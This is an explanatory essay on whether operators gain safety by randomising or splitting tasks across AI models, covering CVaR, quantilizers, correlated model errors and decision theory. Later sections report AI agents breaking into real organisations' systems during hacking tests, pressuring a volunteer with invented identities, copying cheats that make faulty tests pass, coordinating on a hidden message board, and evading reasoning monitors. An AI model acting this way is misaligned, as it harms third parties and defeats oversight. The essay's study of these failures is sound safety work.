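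The statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is another worst-case rule, but it is less sensitive to failures that both models share. It compares the loss in each scenario with the smallest loss possible there. If both models lose 100 in some scenario, the regret is zero because no choice would have helped. The equal mixture's worst regret is therefore 50, against 100 for committing to one model, even when both can fail at once. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) cites earlier work on how much randomising can reduce this kind of regret. The rule makes sense for an operator who has to use one of the two models. If the operator can decline the tasks, the shared failure is avoidable and counts towards regret.

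### Why the worst 5% may not improve

As in the urn game, an equal mixture of two models improves the average in the worst scenario but not the tail. Half of the tasks in that scenario still lose 100, so an operator who applies lower-tail CVaR within each scenario gains nothing from mixing.

With enough models, the operator does gain from randomising. Delage and colleagues extend Ellsberg's urn to K colours, and the player names a colour and loses only if the ball drawn matches it. Rolling a fair K-sided die to choose the colour cuts the chance of losing to 1/K, whatever the urn contains. Their general result on randomising under unknown distributions relies on this game, with K large enough that a 1/K chance of loss is better than a certain loss under the risk measure in question.

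For AI models, the equivalent is K models of which exactly one has a flaw that costs 100 on every task.

| Number of models in an equal mixture | Tasks that fail | Average score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the flawed one) | 100% | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 50% | −50 | −100 |
| 10 | 10% | −10 | −100 |
| 20 | 5% | −5 | −100 |
| 40 | 2.5% | −2.5 | −50 |
| 100 | 1% | −1 | −20 |

The tail doesn't improve at all until there are more than 20 models, or more than 100 if the tail is the worst 1% of tasks. Few operators have that many models to choose from, and it is hard to believe that only one in a hundred could be flawed. Fewer models are enough if the flaw affects only some tasks. But for an operator who judges each scenario by its worst few percent of tasks, not knowing which model is dangerous is a much weaker reason to mix than the two-scenario example suggests.

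### Attackers who exploit predictability

Unlike an unknown flaw, an attacker can respond to the operator's choice. Suppose an attacker knows one trick that makes only A produce something harmful and another that works only on B. If the operator commits to A, the attacker can discover this and use the first trick every time. If the operator tosses a coin for each request, either trick fails half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin. The calculation is the same as in the two-scenario example, and a trick that works on both models has the same effect as a failure they share.

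The operator needs to choose between models A and B at random when facing an attacker. Alternating between them works against an unknown flaw, but an attacker who notices the pattern can time each trick to reach the model it works on.

Researchers who study security games analyse this kind of contest, in which a defender makes a plan, such as a patrol schedule, and an attacker responds to it. Delage and colleagues explain that the defender can gain from randomising when the attacker sees the probabilities but not the resulting choice. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studies a defender, such as a law-enforcement agency, that tries to disrupt an opponent's network. The defender measures risk by CVaR and doesn't know the exact distribution of losses. In numerical experiments, randomising significantly improved the defender's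 results, both on the data used to make the plan and on new data. This is consistent with the proof that CVaR favours a single model, because that proof assumes a single known distribution.

Machine-learning researchers have applied the same idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. An attacker can often alter an image very slightly so that a particular classifier mislabels it. If the defender picks a classifier at random for each image, the attacker has to find a change that fools several of them. Picking at random adds no protection if one change fools them all.

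The operator must hide which model was drawn until the attacker has chosen an attack. The minimax weights can be public, because they are calculated for an opponent who knows them. But an attacker who can tell which model will answer, from a label on the screen or the style of its first reply, can pick an attack that works on that model and succeed every time. An operator who mixes models to defend against attackers should therefore make a new draw for each message rather than for each conversation.

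Secrecy is not enough if the attacker can keep trying. If a fair coin picks between two models on each attempt, a trick that works on only one of them has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If the operator detects half of the failed attempts and blocks the attacker upon detection, a persistent attacker still succeeds two thirds of the time. Detecting every failed attempt reduces the attacker's chance to one half. When a single success is catastrophic, the operator must rely mainly on detecting attempts, and mixing helps by making some attempts fail before one succeeds.

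### Quantilizers

An AI system that chooses among thousands of possible actions has a problem similar to the operator's. The score it uses to rank them may leave out something important, so that one of the top actions would do serious hidden harm, and nobody knows which. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage in her 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The base distribution might describe what a human would be likely to do.

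The bound on hidden costs takes two steps.

1. *No action becomes much more likely.* The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. An action with base probability D(a) therefore gets a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q.
2. *The expected cost can't grow by more than the same factor.* If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action and is never negative, then

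Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q.

The expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which causes 10,000 units of hidden harm and also has the highest score.

| Method | Chance of choosing the harmful plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 10 |
| Draw from the top 10% | 1% | 100 |
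| Draw from the top 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Always choose the top plan | 100% | 10,000 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing at random to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

A smaller q gives a better score but a weaker bound on hidden harm. Suppose hidden harm averages 2 under the base distribution, and the average score is 50 for all actions, 90 for the top 10% and 99 for the top 1%. Subtracting the largest possible average harm, 2/q, leaves 48 for imitating the base distribution (q = 1), 70 for q = 0.1 and −101 for q = 0.01.

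The guarantee depends on the same kind of link between options as a mixture of models does. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is limited, so a huge cost on one action leaves less room for costs on the others. If every action could have a hidden cost of 10,000 at once, randomising would achieve nothing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that Taylor proved no other strategy has a better guarantee under this limit. A strategy that raises some action's probability by a larger factor does worse if the whole hidden cost falls on that action.

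Quantilizers randomise among actions, and the method loses most of its benefit when applied to a short list of models. With five models and equal base probabilities, the top 20% is a single model, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 always picks it. The hidden harm from that model is at most five times the average for the five models.

### Objections to quantilizers

The bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people make a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may make it once in 100. The same calculation also limits the benefits, because if people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, the quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000.

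The bound also assumes that what the score leaves out is always a cost. Suppose half of all actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, but the top 10% by score might all be harmful. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. When hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising the score. *When to use quantilization* argues that a very general AI system may well face unlimited hidden effects, because its actions could have complex consequences far into the future. This makes quantilizers more suitable for narrow tasks.

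Carey tested the method on three computer games with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player can run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Learning systems that maximised the misleading score did badly on the true goal in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did substantially better than systems that imitated human players in only one game, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where they had a theoretical guarantee. Carey suggests that errors came from learning from a sample of human play rather than the full distribution, and from only approximating a true quantilizer.

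Systems that generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score provide related evidence. As N grows, the top candidate is more likely to be one that the scorer has overrated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests on robot-control models with 75 candidates. Without selection, the models completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at some settings, but spreading it too widely lost most of the gain. For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case where the scorer is wrong only about the top 5% of answers. In that case, once there are about 50 candidates, a well-tuned hedge improves the true result by 10% over always taking the top answer.

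*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes an alternative to randomising as a remedy for overrated candidates, which is to lower the scores of answers that look uncertain and then choose the answer with the highest score. If the operator can tell which scores are unreliable, this deals with the problem more directly than randomising does.

Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a harmful action ten times as likely at each step, and so a harmful sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely. One way to limit this is to draw a whole plan at the start, so that the factor of 1/q, here ten, applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, where each choice affects the next, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the best policy.

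A quantilizer might also hand the task to a system that maximises the score, since that is an effective way to score well. MIRI replies that the base distribution can make such delegation very unlikely. This works if the base distribution describes people who rarely build powerful optimisers, but it is less convincing if the top-scoring plans are mostly ways to build one.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* considers an objection to any AI system that randomises. Under an ordinary utility function, a mixture can be the best choice only if every action in it is equally good. An agent that could rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to stop randomising and always take the top action. The paper proposes judging each distribution over actions by the worst of many possible utility functions. A spread of actions then scores better than any single action, because at least one of the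 functions assigns each single action a large loss, so the agent would have no reason to stop randomising. A critical comment on the proposal argues that most of the difficulty is in justifying the limit on hidden costs. The critic argues that, given that limit, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable, because any plan that builds a harmful optimiser must have been very unlikely under the base distribution.

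## The case for spreading many tasks across models, and whether models fail together

CVaR gives no reason to mix models when an operator applies it to single tasks. That can change if the operator applies it to the total loss over many tasks, which matters more to someone who could go bankrupt. Dividing the tasks between models can then make the worst totals much smaller, provided the models don't fail at the same time.

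### A flaw that affects every task

Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. A flawed model fails every task it receives and loses 100 points each time, while a sound model loses nothing. The operator knows these probabilities, and the two flaws are independent.

If the operator gives 100 tasks to one model, there is a 1% chance of losing 10,000 points and a 99% chance of losing nothing. If each model gets 50 tasks, there are three possible totals.

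| Flawed models | Probability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 |
| One | 1.98% | 5,000 |
| Both | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The expected loss is 100 under both plans. The operator now measures tail risk over the worst 1% of possible totals instead of the worst 1% of tasks. Losses here are positive numbers, so a lower CVaR is better. With one model, all of these totals are 10,000. With two, the worst 1% consists of the 0.01% of cases where both models fail and another 0.99% where only one does, so the average is 5,050, or 0.505 of the full loss.

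Splitting the tasks between two models helps because a flaw in one model affects all of its tasks but none of the other's. If every task had an independent 1% chance of failing, one model's total would already average over 100 separate risks, and a second model with the same failure rate would not help.

The benefit also depends on how much of the tail the operator looks at.

| Worst fraction of totals | One model | Equal split |
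|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The worst 5% of cases includes every failure under either plan, so the average loss across those cases is the same for both plans, as is the expected loss. Under the split, the worst 0.01% contains only cases in which both models fail.

An operator who looked only at the worst 1% of outcomes might accept a second model that is much less reliable than the first. If the second model has a 3% chance of a flaw, splitting the tasks equally between the two models gives a tail average of 5,150, against 10,000 for the better model alone. But the expected loss doubles from 100 to 200, so the operator should check both the tail average and the expected loss.

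This argument gives no reason to choose models at random. If the operator tosses a coin for each task, one model usually gets more than 50 tasks, and the average of the worst 1% rises from 5,050 to about 5,440.

### Why CVaR favours splitting a total

CVaR is *subadditive*, which means that the risk of two losses together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y),

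where X and Y are the losses and ρ is the risk measure. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed this as one of four properties that a "coherent" measure should have. The usual argument for it is that a merger shouldn't create extra risk. Another of the four, homogeneity, means that halving a loss halves its risk. In the example, a model with half the tasks has a CVaR of 5,000 instead of 10,000, so the CVaR of the split can't be more than 5,000 + 5,000. (The other two properties are that a larger loss is never less risky, and that a certain gain reduces the risk by its own amount.)

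The proof for CVaR starts with the worst 1% of cases for the total loss. In each of them, the total is the first model's loss plus the second's. The first model's average loss over these cases can't be more than its average over its own worst 1%, and the same is true of the second. Adding the two shows that the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the models' separate CVaRs. The proof doesn't require the models' losses to be independent, but splitting tasks between the models gains nothing if both have their worst cases at the same time.

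This is consistent with the earlier result that mixing makes the tail of single tasks worse, because the two tails form differently. When the operator pools single tasks, the tail can include a larger fraction of one model's tasks than of the other's. In the running example, the worst 5% of the pool contained the worst 1% of A's tasks and the worst 9% of B's. With totals, the tail must consist of the same cases for both models, including cases in which one of them did well.

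VaR is not subadditive. At the 1.5% level it is 0 for one model, because the chance of a flaw is only 1%, but 5,000 for the split, because the chance of at least one flaw is 1.99%. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its rules for market risk, partly because of this weakness. Splitting does make some loss more likely, though, and the higher VaR reflects that drawback.

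### Losses that an operator can't recover from

Splitting the tasks raises the chance of losing at least 5,000 from 1% to 1.99%, and cuts the chance of losing the full 10,000 from 1% to 0.01%. It therefore makes bankruptcy a hundred times less likely for an operator who can survive a loss of 5,000 but not 10,000, and almost twice as likely for one who can't survive a loss of 5,000.

Using more models changes these odds again.

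| Models with equal shares | At least one is flawed | Loss of half or more | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.99% | 5,050 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 2,650 |
| 10 | 9.6% | below 0.00001% | 1,440 |

An operator can avoid ruin from a single flaw by giving no model enough tasks to cause a ruinous loss. If losing half would be ruinous, every model should get less than half, which requires at least three models. With only two, a 60/40 split is better than an equal one because only the model with the larger share can cause ruin by itself, which keeps the chance of ruin at 1%.

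Some failures, though, do their full damage in a single task. A model that leaks a secret does the same damage whether it handles ten tasks or a thousand. If ten models each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, so the operator should use the safest model for every task that involves the secret.

A lower CVaR can also encourage an operator to keep too little in reserve. Suppose the operator sets aside the average of the worst 1% of losses. With one model this is 10,000, which covers every possible loss, but with the split it is 5,050, which leaves the operator 4,950 short if both models fail. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* makes this point about the capital that regulators require of insurers. If a merger lowers the requirement too far, the expected loss beyond the reserve can rise. The paper proposes a further condition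 on the requirement, which VaR satisfies at a suitable confidence level. An operator who splits tasks to reduce the risk of ruin shouldn't spend all of the reserve that splitting appears to free up.

### Losses with an infinite mean

Very heavy-tailed losses can make spreading worse at every threshold. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum loss is x^(−α). A smaller α makes huge losses more common. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average loss does not converge as more losses are recorded.

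*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that if several independent losses have the same Pareto distribution with an infinite mean, any weighted average of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. For example, when the tail index α is ½, a single loss has a 10% chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum, while an equal average of two has a 14.1% chance.

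They extend the theorem to losses that need a rare trigger, such as an earthquake, which is closer to the hidden flaw. Suppose a flaw causes a Pareto loss in proportion to the model's share of the tasks. Splitting the tasks between two models has two effects:

1. *Losses become about twice as frequent*, because either model may have a flaw.
2. *Each loss is half as large.* This multiplies its chance of exceeding a given high level by 2^(−α).

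If we ignore the small chance that both models fail, these effects together multiply the chance of exceeding the level by 2^(1−α). That chance rises by 41% if α is ½, stays the same if α is 1, and halves if α is 2.

When the mean loss is finite, splitting tasks between models with the same loss distribution can't be worse at every loss level. If splitting made losses above each level more likely, it would raise the expected loss, but both plans have the same expected loss. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) adds that diversification makes the total loss less spread out when the losses are independent and share the same finite-mean distribution. For independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, a more even split is worse, according to later work that *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) summarises.

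Whether AI failures are this heavy-tailed is unknown. Chen and colleagues note that insurers and engineers have used infinite-mean models for fraud, nuclear accidents and other large losses. But no operator can lose more than it has, and this cap makes the mean finite, so spreading must then help at some level. The theorem also can't help an operator who uses CVaR choose between the plans, because the CVaR of an infinite-mean loss is infinite under both. It is mainly useful to the operator as a warning that halving the size of a loss may not make up for doubling its frequency.

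### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

The hidden-flaw example assumes that the two models fail independently. The largest body of evidence against this assumption concerns ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 language models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

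| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An operator who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

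*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, using a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues explain that this measure adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right, and accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

These figures don't measure the chance that one model fails when the other does, which the hidden-flaw example depends on. The 60% on HELM covers only cases where both models failed. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

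The router tests by Li and colleagues give a more direct indication of whether models fail together. On 12% of queries, at most three of their 20 small models answered correctly. If each model were right half the time and erred independently, this would happen on only about 0.1% of queries. Some questions are hard for most models, so their ordinary mistakes coincide.

Errors that models share can add up to a large loss for one person. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. A rejected applicant gains little when a second firm uses a different model if that model ranks applicants the same way.

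Using one model to check another raises a related problem. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A model may therefore look safe to an AI judge only because the two share the same weaknesses.

The implications for rare, severe failures are less clear. Multiple-choice errors often come from hard questions or tempting wrong answers, while a hidden flaw might come from tampering with one company's training data, for example. Two models could therefore make many of the same everyday mistakes and still have independent severe flaws, or share a severe flaw despite making different everyday mistakes.

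### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

A series of incidents in 2026 offers some evidence about severe failures. AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden information. In several of these tests, the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

Many of these incidents had a common cause, because the exercises came from one contractor, Irregular, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) linked Irregular to incidents involving models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, as Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. According to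 CyberScoop, Irregular acknowledged "unintentionally" giving models internet access.

The details were sometimes almost identical. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real website, which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs. OpenAI (2026) describes the same kind of coincidence in an Irregular exercise, with the same result.

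Dividing the work among these four companies' models would have done little to protect anyone who ran them all in the faulty environment. But not every incident had this cause. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors with an earlier OpenAI case, in which an AI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. That incident ended with a break-in at Hugging Face.

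The models behaved differently once they were online. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A research model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic (2026) later found that this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when rerun from points in the same transcript.

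Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. If an operator unknowingly ran many tasks in conditions like these, about 80% would lead to harm with Mythos 5, 30% with Opus 5 and 55% with an equal split. A cause in the environment affects both models in the same cases, so splitting the tasks only averages their failure rates. The operator would do better to give every task to the safer model.

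Tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found large differences between models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, this time with internet access that AISI gave them deliberately. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

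| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

An operator choosing between these models would have good reason to avoid Mythos 5. But the runs affected one another, so the table provides less evidence than it appears to. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run also depended on another model's failure. According to OpenAI, its model reused an access token that the other company's agent had left on the internet.

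None of these reports gives the chance that two companies' models fail together. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. That fraction doesn't show how often a model would break in when a fault gave it the opportunity. All the models had also been told to hack something and were running without their usual safeguards, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary work.

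The incidents also showed that a monitor can fail along with the model it monitors. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An operator may get more independent protection from a different kind of check than from another language model reading the same text.

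### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models that fail independently when tested separately may no longer do so when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

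When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which labelled any that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In some experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the record and varied their number. The effect appeared in three OpenAI models that rarely or only sometimes cheated without such an example.

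| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Two agents' failures are no longer independent when one can see the other's accepted cheat. On GPT-4.1's figures, two agents that each cheat 9% of the time would both cheat in 0.8% of cases if neither could see the other's work. If the second agent saw the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat in about 7.7% of cases, almost ten times as many.

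Using a different company's model could break the chain. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite elsewhere, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An operator would have to test on its own tasks how well each model resists copying cheats.

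Catching a cheat doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early on. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the original cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it.

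Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% if not. The spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on agents seeing an example themselves, so an operator may be able to contain it by keeping agents' records separate.

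These experiments are stronger evidence of a cause than the break-ins, because Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophes. Every task contained a temptation to cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating on a programming test also does little harm by itself, so a model that copies a dishonest program might still refuse to copy an attack on a real company.

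There are signs of similar spread in less controlled settings. tbreak summarises *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a 2026 study of agents that solved mathematical problems and shared a library of results. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, which helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fake proofs, but they had no way to stop the others.

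Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how bad behaviour seems to have spread among them. But it cautions that the board may have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway, because an agent would probably have found it only if it was already looking for ways to cheat.

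Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks that ordinary means of communication between agents, such as email and shared documents, would be enough to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next. Giving half of the tasks to another model offers little protection against this if both models read the same inbox.

### If models share most of their failures

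No source gives a reliable figure for how often severe failures coincide, but the hidden-flaw example can show how much the overlap matters. Suppose each model still has a 1% chance of a flaw, and 60% of each model's flaws also affect the other. Both models then fail in 0.6% of cases, and exactly one fails in 0.8%.

The worst 1% of totals for an equal split now consists of 0.6 percentage points at 10,000 and 0.4 at 5,000. The average is 8,000, or 0.8 of the full loss, compared with 0.505 when the flaws were independent. In general, if a share s of each model's flaws also affects the other, the average is (1 + s)/2 of the full loss. (This 60% is an assumption, unrelated to the 60% from HELM.)

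| Share of each model's flaws that affect both | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing half or more | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent flaws) | 0.01% | 1.99% | 5,050 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6,000 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 8,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

Shared flaws make splitting tasks between two models less useful to an operator who can survive losing half but not everything. An equal split cuts the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.01% if the models fail independently, but if they share 60% of their flaws, the chance falls only to 0.6%. For an operator who would be ruined by losing half, an equal split is safer when the models fail together, because failures then happen on fewer occasions.

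Adding models does little to protect against a cause of failure they all share. If ten models share a 0.6% risk of failing together, and each also has a separate 0.4% risk, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is still about 6,500, and adding more models can't bring it below 6,000. Suppose the operator instead keeps two models and reduces the shared risk from 0.6% to 0.1%, perhaps by running them in separate environments with separate credentials and records. That average then falls to 5,000, and the expected loss halves from 100 to 50.

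## Whether a preference for randomising can be rational

An operator who splits tasks among models to protect a total doesn't need a lottery, because a fixed division works at least as well. But some criteria rate a coin toss between two models above either model, and many people would call that a mistake. The toss can only produce one of the two models, so an operator who values the toss more than either model is sure to end up with something they value less than the toss.

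### Independence and betweenness

Expected utility theory rules out such preferences with its independence axiom. Suppose p and q are outcome distributions, and p is at least as good as q. The axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when we mix both with any third distribution r in the same proportion α:

αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

When r is p itself, the left side is p and the right side is a mixture of p and q. So no mixture of the two can be better than p.

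Many people's choices violate the independence axiom. In one version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with each option mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so reversing the preference violates independence.

Betweenness, a weaker axiom that the economists Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel studied in the 1980s, does allow it. It requires only that if two distributions are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good. But *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone whose preferences satisfy betweenness has no desire to mix. Suppose p is better than q, but some mixture m of the two is better than p. If preferences change gradually, some mixture between q and m is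 exactly as good as p. Then m lies between two equally good distributions, so by betweenness it is only as good as p, which contradicts the assumption that it is better.

Delage and colleagues discuss expectiles, a family of criteria that satisfy betweenness but not independence. An expectile is the score e at which the average shortfall below e, multiplied by a penalty, equals the average excess above e. With a penalty of ten, model A from the running example scores −9.2, model B −15.8 and their equal mixture −13.4, which is between the two.

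Lower-tail CVaR violates betweenness, but in a way that discourages mixing. When A and B had the same CVaR over the worst thirtieth of tasks, their equal mixture had a lower CVaR than either. Someone who gives up both axioms may therefore either like or dislike mixing.

### Criteria that favour a draw

In 1985 the economist Mark Machina suggested that people who give different answers to the same question may be mixing on purpose, because they like a mixture of two equally good options better than either. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned this idea into a general model. A person considers every mixture that the available options allow and picks the best. The draw has no value in itself and matters only for the distribution of results it produces. (Economists call preferences that favour mixtures "convex", although they correspond to a criterion that is quasiconcave in mixtures.)

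One example is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed in the 1980s. It gives a distribution the value

Σ u(xᵢ) × [f(chance of scoring xᵢ or more) − f(chance of scoring more than xᵢ)],

where u is a utility function and f reweights probabilities. This is the distortion formula with utilities in place of raw scores, so a concave f favours mixing and a convex f discourages it, whatever the utility function.

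A less obvious example is the mean minus the semi-deviation, where the semi-deviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. This criterion is cautious and meets all four conditions for a coherent risk measure, but Delage and colleagues prove that it can favour a random draw. In their numerical example the gain is small, from −1 to −0.99. Cassel and colleagues remarked that they could find no interesting measure under which a mixture wins. Despite the small gain, this criterion is a more serious exception to that remark than the Gini deviation.

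The gain comes from a change in the benchmark against which losses are measured. The example of the manager with five projects shows this more clearly, this time with known odds. The manager now scores each option by its mean minus its semi-variance, the average squared shortfall below the mean, with amounts again in millions of dollars. The best single project, project 2, scores 0.53, while a draw that picks project 1 with 81% probability and project 4 with 19% scores 0.69. Project 4 loses 0.10 half the time. That result is 2.75 below the project's own mean but only 1.02 below the mixture's much lower mean, so the same loss counts for less in the mixture.

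That is a poor reason for an operator to mix, and mixing models A and B doesn't help. The mean minus semi-deviation is −10.9 for A alone, −11.3 for the equal mixture and −11.5 for B alone.

### Not knowing how bad a failure is

A better case for being both cautious and fond of mixing comes from Cerreia‐Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*. They describe someone who isn't sure how to value results and has several utility functions in mind. For each function v, this person works out a distribution's certainty equivalent, the sure result that would be exactly as good, and then goes by the lowest:

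V(p) = the minimum, over v, of v⁻¹(E_p[v]).

An operator could be in this position if it knows how often each model fails but not how much worse an outcome of −100 is than one of −30. Suppose it considers two scales of harm. Both count losses of up to 10 points at face value and give larger losses extra weight, so an operator using either scale alone would be risk-averse. All the expected harms below are under 10, so each certainty equivalent is the expected harm with a minus sign.

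| Scale | Harm of a −30 | Harm of a −100 | Model A | Model B | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 700 | −7 | −3 | −5 |
| Second | 70 | 300 | −3 | −7 | −5 |
| Lower of the two | | | −7 | −7 | −5 |

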